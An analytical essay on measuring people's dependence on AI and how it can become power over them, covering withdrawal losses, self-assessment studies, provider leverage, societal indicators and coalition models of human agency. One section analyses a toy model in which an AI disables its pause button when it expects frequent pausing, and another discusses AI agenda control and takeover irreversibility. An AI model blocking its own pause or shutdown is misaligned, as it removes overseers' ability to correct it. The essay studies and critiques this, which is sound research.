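Suppose an analyst knows the bookkeeper's four goals and her chance of reaching each, but not how much each goal matters to her. The table shows her average loss under several sets of weights for the goals, assuming she can re-plan.

| Weights | Loss if only A disappears | Loss without any AI |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.055 | 0.435 |
| Payroll 0.7, the others 0.1 each | 0.034 | 0.23 |
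| Loan 0.7, the others 0.1 each | 0.082 | 0.59 |
| Lowest possible | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Highest possible | 0.10 | 0.70 |

A weighted average always lies between the smallest and largest losses for a single goal, so the last two rows are the limits for any weights. Her loss without AI could be anywhere from 0.09, if she cares only about the payroll, to 0.70, if she cares only about the loan. An analyst who doesn't know her weights can only guess that it is 0.435.

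But some comparisons don't require the weights. Losing all AI is worse than losing A alone for every goal, from 4.5 times as bad for the payroll to 11 times as bad for the tax return. Her employer can therefore be sure that losing all AI would hurt her more, even if he doesn't know how much she cares about each goal. The two ranges in the table overlap slightly only because they allow different weights for each loss, whereas a comparison between the losses should use the same weights for both.

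Other comparisons depend on the weights. Suppose a colleague with the same four goals would lose 0.30 on the payroll without AI and 0.20 on each of the others. The bookkeeper loses less than the colleague on the payroll and more on the other three goals. If those three have equal weight, the bookkeeper is more dependent unless the payroll has more than 62.5 percent of the total weight. The employer can probably say whether it does, even if he couldn't give each goal an exact weight.

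Knowing a little about the weights can narrow the bounds considerably. If every goal has a weight of at least 0.1, the loss without AI must be between 0.23 and 0.59. If the analyst knows only that the payroll matters at least as much as any other goal, the upper limit falls from 0.70 to 0.45.

Bounds can also allow for goals missing from the list. Suppose she has a fifth goal, and the analyst knows only that it has at most a fifth of the weight and that AI doesn't make it harder to reach. With equal weights for the other four, her loss is between 0.35 and 0.55. If the analyst doesn't know whether the old payroll package still works, her loss with four equally weighted goals is between 0.435 and 0.585. This range widens to between 0.23 and 0.65 if payroll has a weight of 0.7, so checking a fallback is most valuable when the goal it serves is important.

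Bounds on dependence are only as reliable as the limits used to calculate them. If the analyst can't rule out a large unknown goal, the range they can justify may be too wide to support any decision.

### What people believe about their own dependence

Asking people would be the simplest way to learn their goals and fallbacks, but they can overestimate or underestimate how much they need a system. Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish objective dependence from subjective dependence, which is what an agent believes about its own dependence. For example, people may rely on a helper who can't do the job, even though they could do it themselves.

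They also argue that someone who doesn't know she has a power doesn't really have it, because she won't decide to use it. If the bookkeeper has forgotten her payroll package, her loss is 0.09 if she would remember it in time and 0.69 if she wouldn't. If there is a 60 percent chance that she would, her chance of running the payroll without AI is 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.66, and her loss is 0.33. A colleague who reminds her of the package reduces her loss to 0.09 without teaching her anything.

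People act on their beliefs about how much they depend on AI, so those beliefs predict behaviour better than their actual dependence does, but they are worse at predicting what happens in an outage. In *Dependence Networks and Trust in Agents Societies* (2023), Falcone and Sapienza simulate humans and robots that need each other's help to stack blocks. They observe that only someone outside the simulated world can know who objectively depends on whom. The agents, much like a regulator, have to act on incomplete beliefs about who can do what, and they find partners by declaring their goals on a shared board. They can't observe even their own competence directly, so they estimate it from past successes and failures.

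*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) examined what happens when people overrate themselves. In a judge-advisor experiment, 249 people answered logic questions with advice from an AI that was right on four out of every six. After six questions, participants guessed how many they had got right with the advice.

| Participants' guess | Share of disagreements in which they switched to the AI's answer | Final answers correct |
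|---|---|---|
| Too low | 50% | 72% |
| Accurate | 53% | 61% |
| Too high | 32% | 45% |

People who overrated their results took less advice and did worse, which fits the idea that an illusion of competence leads people to reject help they need. But part of this pattern comes from grouping people by whether they overrated their results, because someone who gets only two questions right through bad luck is more likely to have guessed too high than someone who gets five right. The accuracy figures therefore exaggerate the effect of the illusion. Participants also guessed how well they had done with the AI, so their guesses don't show how well they thought they would do without it, which is what a belief about dependence concerns.

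Some participants then took a short tutorial that explained their mistakes. It made their guesses more accurate. Those who had overrated themselves improved from 46 to 51 percent, which could be chance, while those who had underrated themselves fell from 73 to 55 percent. The study suggests that the tutorial may have made the second group feel superior to the AI. But a group selected for an unusually good first round will tend to do worse in the next one anyway, which could also explain the drop.

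Later studies found that people also misjudge their own performance when they use more capable AI. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None the Wiser*, Daniela Fernandes and colleagues had 246 people solve law-school admission questions with ChatGPT. Participants scored higher than people usually do on the test, but they overestimated their scores by more than they had gained. The weakest performers usually overrate themselves the most, but this pattern disappeared in the study.

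METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, came closer to comparing believed and actual dependence in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen programmers worked on 246 tasks, and METR randomly decided for each task whether AI was allowed. Afterwards the programmers believed AI had saved them about 20 percent of their time, but they had taken 19 percent longer with it. The result applies to the tools of early 2025. In 2026, METR reported that programmers were probably faster with newer tools, but that it could no longer measure this reliably, partly because many avoided submitting tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

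### What each way out assumes

Researchers have several ways to measure dependence when goals and plans are hidden. Each replaces the missing information with an assumption.

| Method | What it requires | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Asking people | Interviews or surveys | People know their goals and fallbacks, and answer honestly |
| Learning goals from behaviour | Detailed records of individuals | The analyst has a good model of people's mistakes |
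| Averaging over possible goals | Statistics about people in general | The set of goals and their weights are reasonable |
| Mixing learning and averaging | Both kinds of data | The weights change at a sensible rate |
| Reporting bounds | A list of goals and the loss for each | Nothing large is missing from the list |
| Testing fallbacks | Some time without AI | The test resembles a real loss of AI |

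Asking the bookkeeper is easy, and she knows more about her reasons than anyone else does. But even honest answers can be unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people judge their own values differently when an interviewer changes the order of the questions.

Assistance games, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016 as "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning", are a way for an AI system to learn a person's goals while helping her. Both try to maximise the person's reward, but only she knows what it is at the start. The system updates its estimate of the reward as it observes her actions. She has a reason to make her goals clear, for example by correcting a draft, because the system will then help her more.

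Suppose A thinks it equally likely that the payroll or the loan has a weight of 0.7. Its estimate of her loss without AI is then 0.41, halfway between 0.23 and 0.59. She asks for the forecast first, which A expects 80 percent of the time if the loan matters most and 30 percent of the time if the payroll does. A therefore raises its probability that the loan matters most from 50 to 73 percent, and its estimate of her loss to 0.49. But if she would have started with the forecast in either case, say because the bank's deadline comes first, her choice is no evidence of which matters more, and the estimate should have stayed at 0.41. The method works only if A is right about how she turns goals into actions, which behaviour alone can't establish. Heitzig and Potham also object that assistance games require a true and identifiable utility function, while people's goals change.

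Their own metric averages over possible goals instead, but it still needs a model of what a person would do if she had each one. An analyst can't learn such a model just by watching people whose goals are unknown, for the reason Armstrong and Mindermann give. An experimenter can avoid this problem by assigning the goal. For example, a researcher who pays forty bookkeepers to file the same practice tax return without AI knows what they are trying to do and can measure how well they do it.

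Heitzig and Potham suggest a middle course, in which the system starts without any beliefs about a person's goals, gradually learns how likely each goal is, and weights it accordingly. How fast the system learns and forgets determines whether it behaves more like an assistant that serves particular goals or more like one that only preserves options.

The same idea works for the withdrawal loss. If the analyst starts with equal weights and moves halfway towards the estimate that gives the loan a weight of 0.7, the bookkeeper's loss is 0.51, halfway between 0.435 and 0.59. If new evidence stops coming in, the weights can gradually return towards equality. This is a sensible compromise, but somebody also has to choose the speed of learning.

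Testing a fallback is the only method in the table that directly measures how well a person does without AI. The formula that Falcone and Sapienza use for estimating competence suggests how much a few tests can achieve:

estimated chance = (successes + 1) / (successes + failures + 2)

A fallback that nobody has tried gets an estimate of 0.50, which here reflects only a lack of evidence. One successful payroll run by hand raises the estimate to 0.67, and eight without a failure raise it to 0.90. The tests don't measure how much she cares about the payroll, so they work best together with bounds on the weights. Some goals are also harder to test than others. The firm can't reasonably send the bank eight loan applications to see how many succeed, but it could ask an outside accountant to grade a forecast she wrote alone.

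### Privacy and false reports

Learning someone's goals requires a lot of information about them. The bookkeeper's requests may reveal that the firm is close to bankruptcy, and the messages people send to a companion app can be far more personal. Averaging over possible goals avoids much of this intrusion if, as Heitzig and Potham expect, statistics about people in general are enough. Setting bounds on the weights requires even less information. Testing fallbacks doesn't require anyone to read private messages, but it produces a record of how well each employee works without help.

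That record gives people a reason to distort the results. If the bookkeeper thinks her employer will use the test to decide whom to dismiss, she may practise for it in secret and look less dependent than she usually is. If she thinks he will use it to decide who keeps a licence for A, she may do badly on purpose. A researcher who reports only group results would remove much of the incentive, but could not tell any one person which skill to practise.

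People may also misreport their goals. Suppose B's maker announces that in an outage it will reserve its spare capacity for customers whose loans are at stake. Many customers would then claim to be applying for a loan, and the capacity would no longer go to those who need it most.

Firms have similar incentives. A firm that wants to reassure a regulator can overstate how well its staff would manage without AI, and A's maker may advertise to customers that they can't do without A while telling the regulator that they could easily leave. The regulator could assume the least favourable plausible figure until a firm demonstrates a better one, without having to settle who is right. The bookkeeper's firm, for example, would have to report a loss of 0.585 until it had shown that the payroll package works, and 0.435 afterwards. The firm would gain by running the test, and the regulator would not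 need to see anyone's conversations with A.

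## When dependence gives others power over people

A regulator that knew all of the bookkeeper's losses could tell how badly she would do without A, but not whether anyone could use her dependence against her. Emerson equated one party's dependence with the other party's power, but when someone depends on software, it isn't obvious who the other party is.

A person's dependence on an AI system gives someone else power over her only if they can withhold the system or set the terms on which she gets it, and can make either conditional on what she does.

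### Who can withhold the system?

That depends on where the model runs and how much it can do on its own.

| How she gets AI | Who can withhold it or set terms |
|---|---|
| A runs on its maker's servers | The maker, and her employer, who pays for the licence |
| An open-weight model runs on the firm's machines | Her employer |
| An open-weight model runs on her own laptop | Nobody |
| A acts on its own and holds the firm's passwords | Possibly A itself, as well as its maker and her employer |

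In the third case she may depend heavily on the model, but that gives nobody power over her. The fourth case matters most to people who worry about losing control of AI. A would have this kind of power if it pursued some objective and withheld its work, or the passwords, when that served the objective, even if it had no feelings or ambitions. A program that just reads invoices on request can't do this, however much she needs it.

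Others can also use an AI system to exercise power over people who don't depend on it. Noema's *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* describes how the Dutch government monitored welfare benefits with automated systems and little human involvement. More than 20,000 families were falsely accused of fraud, which contributed to the government's resignation in 2021. These families would have been better off without the system. They depended on the benefits, which the government controlled.

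It is harder to say who has the power when a few companies' systems act for many people. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) warns that a few companies and models may in effect make decisions that millions of people used to make separately. This could concentrate power in a small group or move it away from humans entirely. Voters can remove a president who takes more risks than they like, but they might have no similar way to remove a widely used model.

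### What a provider could demand

A rough way to measure a provider's power is to ask how much more a customer would pay to keep the service. Suppose each of the bookkeeper's four goals is worth £5,000 a month to her firm, so that an average loss of 0.01 costs it £200. Leaving out the present fees, which are small, the most that A's maker could demand would be:

- £1,100 a month if she can move to B (a loss of 0.055)
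- £8,700 a month if the maker buys B and no other AI system is available (0.435)
- £15,200 for the current month if it can cut her off at once and she has no time to change her plan (0.76)

A contract that required a month's notice would reduce the last figure to £1,100, as long as B was still independent. The contract wouldn't make her any better at her work or A any less useful.

These figures are upper limits. A company that charges ten thousand customers the same price can't demand from each one exactly what she would lose without the service. A threat to cut off a customer also has to be believable, and carrying it out in the middle of her payroll would frighten the company's other customers.

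Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, apply Emerson's theory to what AI systems remember. They argue that the firm running the system typically holds the power, because it can record and search the shared history far better than the customer can. In one of their examples, a customer disputes a refused loan, and the provider cites old conversations that the customer has no record of. They also argue that the firm has this power even if it never uses it, since people who know that a system remembers everything may censor themselves. They expect deletion tools, visible logs and data protection law to weaken these effects. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test its predictions, but its point about records applies to the bookkeeper. If A's maker holds three years of notes on how she treats unusual invoices, and she can't take them with her, she will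 lose more than 0.055 by moving to B.

### How far AI companies depend on people

A's maker also depends on its customers. If ten thousand of them each pay £200 a month, the bookkeeper's departure costs the maker £200 out of £2 million, while she loses £1,100, so her threat to leave is weak. If all ten thousand left together, the maker would lose all £2 million, so a customers' association could have power that none of its members has alone. It has that power only if the customers have another system to switch to. If B could take on just a fifth of them, leaving would cost each customer about £7,200 a month on average, and the maker might reasonably doubt that they would leave.

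AI systems themselves depend on people who build chips, repair data centres and keep the electricity on. As long as this is true, those people can stop a system by stopping work, though this would also harm everyone who uses it.

Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about whole institutions. States need citizens to pay taxes, run the administration and serve in the army, which gives governments a reason to educate people and listen to them. Even a dictator needs human security forces, who may refuse an order. "Rentier states", which live mainly on income such as oil revenue, need their citizens less and can ignore them more easily. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI could have the same effect in any country if taxes on AI profits replace taxes on wages and machines replace officials and soldiers.

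The same thing can happen inside a firm. Suppose A could achieve the four goals without the bookkeeper only 20 percent of the time on average. Her employer would then lose 0.91 − 0.20 = 0.71 if she left and he couldn't replace her. If a new version of A could achieve the goals without her 85 percent of the time, he would lose only 0.06. She does as well with A as before, and her loss without AI is still 0.435, but she is in a much worse position to ask for a pay rise.

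A measure of only how much people depend on AI would miss this change. If people and the firms or governments that run the systems would both lose a lot if they stopped dealing with each other, each has a reason to keep the other satisfied. But if the firms or governments would lose almost nothing, people who would lose a lot have to rely on law or goodwill instead. Finding out whether dependence is turning into power therefore requires measuring how much each side depends on the other.

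### When switching off costs too much

Dependence can also take away people's control of a system without anyone making a threat. Suppose a town has the legal authority to switch off an AI system that runs its water supply, and a serious fault in the system would do 100 units of damage. If a day without the system does 1 unit of damage, the town should switch it off for a day to check it whenever the chance of a fault is above 1 percent. Ten years later, the town has dismissed the staff who could run the supply by hand, and a day without the system does 30 units of damage. The town should now switch the system off only if the chance of a fault is above 30 percent.

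A warning that puts the chance at 10 percent would have been enough to stop the system in the first year but isn't in the tenth, even though the law hasn't changed and the switch still works. By this calculation, the official is right to leave the system running, and the town made its mistake earlier, when it let the alternative disappear.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that people can delegate and still keep the right to decide, ways of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Permanent disempowerment would require people to hand over important authority, lose influence, and then lose every realistic way to restore it. Each of these steps needs its own evidence. The town in the example has handed over important authority and lost some influence, but it could still hire and train new staff.

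### A pause button that the system may disable

Heitzig and Potham use a simple model of one person and one AI system to examine whether a system designed to protect human power would be easy to switch off. The person has *y* bits of power while the system is active and a smaller amount, *x*, while it is paused. The system can enable or disable a pause button. A working button adds one bit to her power, because she can then combine any other goal with having the system paused or running. The system predicts that, if it enables the button, she will keep the system paused for a share *p* of the time.

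A simplified version of the calculation compares her average power in the two cases:

- Button enabled: y + 1 − p(y − x)
- Button disabled: y

Enabling the button is better only if the bit it adds is worth more than the power she loses during pauses, which means:

p < 1 / (y − x)

With 100 bits while the system is active and 90 while it is paused, the limit on expected pauses is one in ten. In Heitzig and Potham's simulation, which gives extra weight to times when people have little power, it is about one in eleven. If the system expects more pauses than that, it disables the button, so it would stop the people most determined to pause it.

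The model also includes a button that destroys the system. The system is much less likely to enable this one, because its help would be lost permanently. With the same figures and a 5 percent chance of a pause, Heitzig and Potham's approximation implies that the system would leave the destroy button working only if the chance of someone pressing it at each step was below about one in a thousand.

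The proof contains a step that seems not to match the rest of the paper. It scores a state by raising the number of bits to a negative power, whereas the objective in the main text uses 2 raised to minus the number of bits, which penalises large losses far more. With the main text's formula, the two settings for aversion to inequality at 1, and almost no discounting of the future, the condition becomes:

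p < 1 / (2^(y − x) − 1)

For a loss of ten bits, the limit falls from about one in eleven to about one in a thousand. The same formula gives these limits for the bookkeeper, using her losses in bits calculated earlier.

| Her situation while A is paused | Loss in bits | A enables the pause button if it expects to be paused |
|---|---|---|
| She can use B | 0.17 | Any share of the time |
| No AI at all, free to re-plan | 1.44 | Less than 58% of the time |
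| She keeps her current plan | 4.57 | Less than 4% of the time |

The more she depends on A, the less likely A is to let her pause it. If her firm keeps B ready, A has no incentive to block a pause.

Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether such refusals are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase human power as the system measures it. But the model assumes that the person always has more power while the system is running. People want a pause button mainly for cases where that assumption is false. The system also relies on its own estimate of how much she needs it. If that estimate is too high, the system will block a pause that would have done her little harm, and she won't get the chance to show that the estimate was wrong.

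The result comes from a toy model, and no one has shown that a real system would behave this way. But it shows that designing a system to preserve people's power to reach their goals doesn't guarantee that they keep power over the system.

### Indicators for a whole society

No country can calculate a withdrawal loss for every citizen, so Kulveit and colleagues suggest indicators that governments could follow over time.

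| Area | Proposed indicators |
|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's share of national income; AI's share, counted separately from labour and capital; the share of major company decisions that AI systems mostly make; how much AI systems spend without supervision |
| Culture | The share of popular content that people mostly make; how common and how deep relationships with AI are; how well AI systems can persuade people or create new ideologies |
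| Politics | The complexity of legislation; the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security forces; whether elections and other democratic mechanisms still change outcomes |

The economic indicators mostly measure how much the economy depends on people, which a withdrawal loss doesn't capture. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour has received about 60 percent of American national income for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of it. A lasting fall in labour's share would suggest that firms need workers less. It wouldn't show that people are poorer, because they might live well on investments or state payments while losing influence over what the economy produces.

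Several other indicators are difficult to interpret. Tax law was hard to read long before chatbots existed, so complex legislation is weak evidence that AI has made the law incomprehensible. Counting the decisions that AI "mostly" makes requires a rule for classifying cases such as an owner spending ten seconds approving an AI's recommendation.

An indicator can also improve in one area because the problem has moved to another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen a generous income. Household finances would look healthy, but citizens would depend on a state that no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues therefore recommend tracking how the areas affect each other, including the use of AI in lobbying. They propose these indicators as a research programme and don't specify what level of any indicator should cause alarm.

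### Counting who can decide

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) of RAND, an American policy research organisation, focus on group decisions. Their model uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. A coalition is decisive if it gets its way whenever its members agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it being decisive.

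Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They also identify three routes by which AI can reduce human influence:

- **Disenfranchisement:** fewer people take part in decisions.
- **AI enfranchisement:** AI systems become members of the groups that decide.
- **Agenda control:** AI systems shape which options people get to consider.

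In an invented example that shows how the metrics respond, a firm's owner, its bookkeeper and an outside accountant choose a loan offer by majority vote, so any two of them can decide the outcome.

| Arrangement | Minimal decisive coalitions | Size | Coalitions with people only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three vote | Owner + bookkeeper; owner + accountant; bookkeeper + accountant | 2 | 3 of 3 |
| The accountant loses her vote, and the other two must agree | Owner + bookkeeper | 2 | 1 of 1 |
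| A takes over the accountant's vote | Owner + bookkeeper; owner + A; bookkeeper + A | 2 | 1 of 3 |
| All three vote, but A selects the offers they see | For an offer that A might leave out: A + any two people | 3 | 0 of 3 |
| A chooses the loan alone | A | 1 | 0 of 1 |

The fourth arrangement is the easiest to miss, because anyone at the meeting would see three people vote freely and would find the same three coalitions as at the start. But if the best offer came from a bank that A had filtered out, no group of people could choose it without A's help. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three routes because people don't know about the options they never see.

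In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. This alone is a poor test of whether AI has taken over, because the same structure describes a shop whose owner has always decided everything, or a couple who do nothing unless they both agree. Who belongs to the remaining coalition matters more than whether there is only one.

Counting coalitions can also make people look more influential than they are. If the owner shares the vote with A and B, there are three minimal coalitions, and two of them include him. But if both systems run on the same base model and nearly always agree, he will rarely win when he disagrees with them.

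Boudreaux gives three reasons why the end state could be irreversible. The AI systems would have to agree to return power, people might no longer have the skills to take it back, and removing AI from so many institutions would be expensive and complicated. The first reason is about the systems' power, but the other two are about dependence and could prevent people from regaining control even if every system followed instructions. A theoretical model that MIT describes supports the worry about skills. In the model, very accurate AI gives people less reason to learn for themselves, and because their learning also maintains the community's shared knowledge, that knowledge can decline past a tipping point.

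Moon and Boudreaux recommend minimum levels of human participation in areas such as elections, the military and critical infrastructure, and regular checks on whether an organisation could restore human decision-making. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) uses social choice theory to design ways for groups to control AI. It treats a deployed system as a rule that turns many people's preferences into one outcome, and judges the rule by the theory's standard criteria. Applying this method to A could show whether its ten thousand customers have any say in how it behaves.

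### Electricity, doctors and the ability to refuse

People have depended on electricity companies and doctors for generations without being ruled by them, which is a good objection to the idea that dependence is power. The limits on these companies and doctors help explain why. In many countries, regulators limit what an electricity company can charge, and the company can't lawfully disconnect a household because of how it votes. A patient can usually refuse a treatment or ask another doctor. Doctors also need patients, and they can't all change their advice at once.

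Some of these protections took a great deal of law to establish, and AI won't have them automatically. A company can change a model for all its users overnight. A model can also influence people's decisions, as a doctor can but an electricity supply can't. So the comparison shows that deep dependence can be safe, but not that dependence on AI already is.

A related objection is that figures on how widely people use AI don't distinguish uses that empower them from uses that disempower them. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues that if everyone used AI to write all their code, they wouldn't necessarily be disempowered, and many would be glad of the help. Boudreaux says his own agency has grown in many ways, since he can now build apps and simulations he never expected to make. Kulveit and colleagues list the same distinction among the open research questions.

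The two kinds of use differ largely in whether people can still refuse, override, switch and reverse. Suppose two bookkeepers at different firms use A for every filing, so they would get the same score on any survey of adoption.

| Ability | First bookkeeper | Second bookkeeper |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | May do a filing by hand if she prefers | Must use A for every filing |
| Override | Her corrections take effect at once | Her corrections wait a week for approval, after the filing has gone out |
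| Switch | Worked with B for a week last year | Can't get her records out of A |
| Reverse | Runs one payroll a quarter without AI | Works at a firm where nobody remembers how |

Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision an AI system handles. The override rate is ambiguous on its own. If both bookkeepers override A on 2 filings out of 100, they may be careless, or A may be right about the other 98. Their employers could find out by planting 20 faulty filings in a reliance drill. If the first bookkeeper catches 18 and the second catches 1, the second is approving filings without really checking them.

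A comment on the same post warns that planted errors mostly test for failures the tester expects. Such tests can also miss institutional problems, such as a reviewer who notices a mistake but says nothing for fear of liability, or a firm that responds too slowly. The test should therefore record whether each correction changed the filing in time.

The post also suggests asking people whether they feel disempowered and testing how well they can predict what a system will do. An artist who can use AI to produce the picture she had in mind has gained an ability, but one who can only pick the best of whatever the system produces has less control over the result, even if the pictures are just as good.

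The four abilities protect people from different things. The ability to refuse or override limits what an employer or a system can impose on the bookkeeper from day to day, while the ability to switch limits what A's maker can demand. The ability to reverse matters most when an authority wants to halt AI as a whole.
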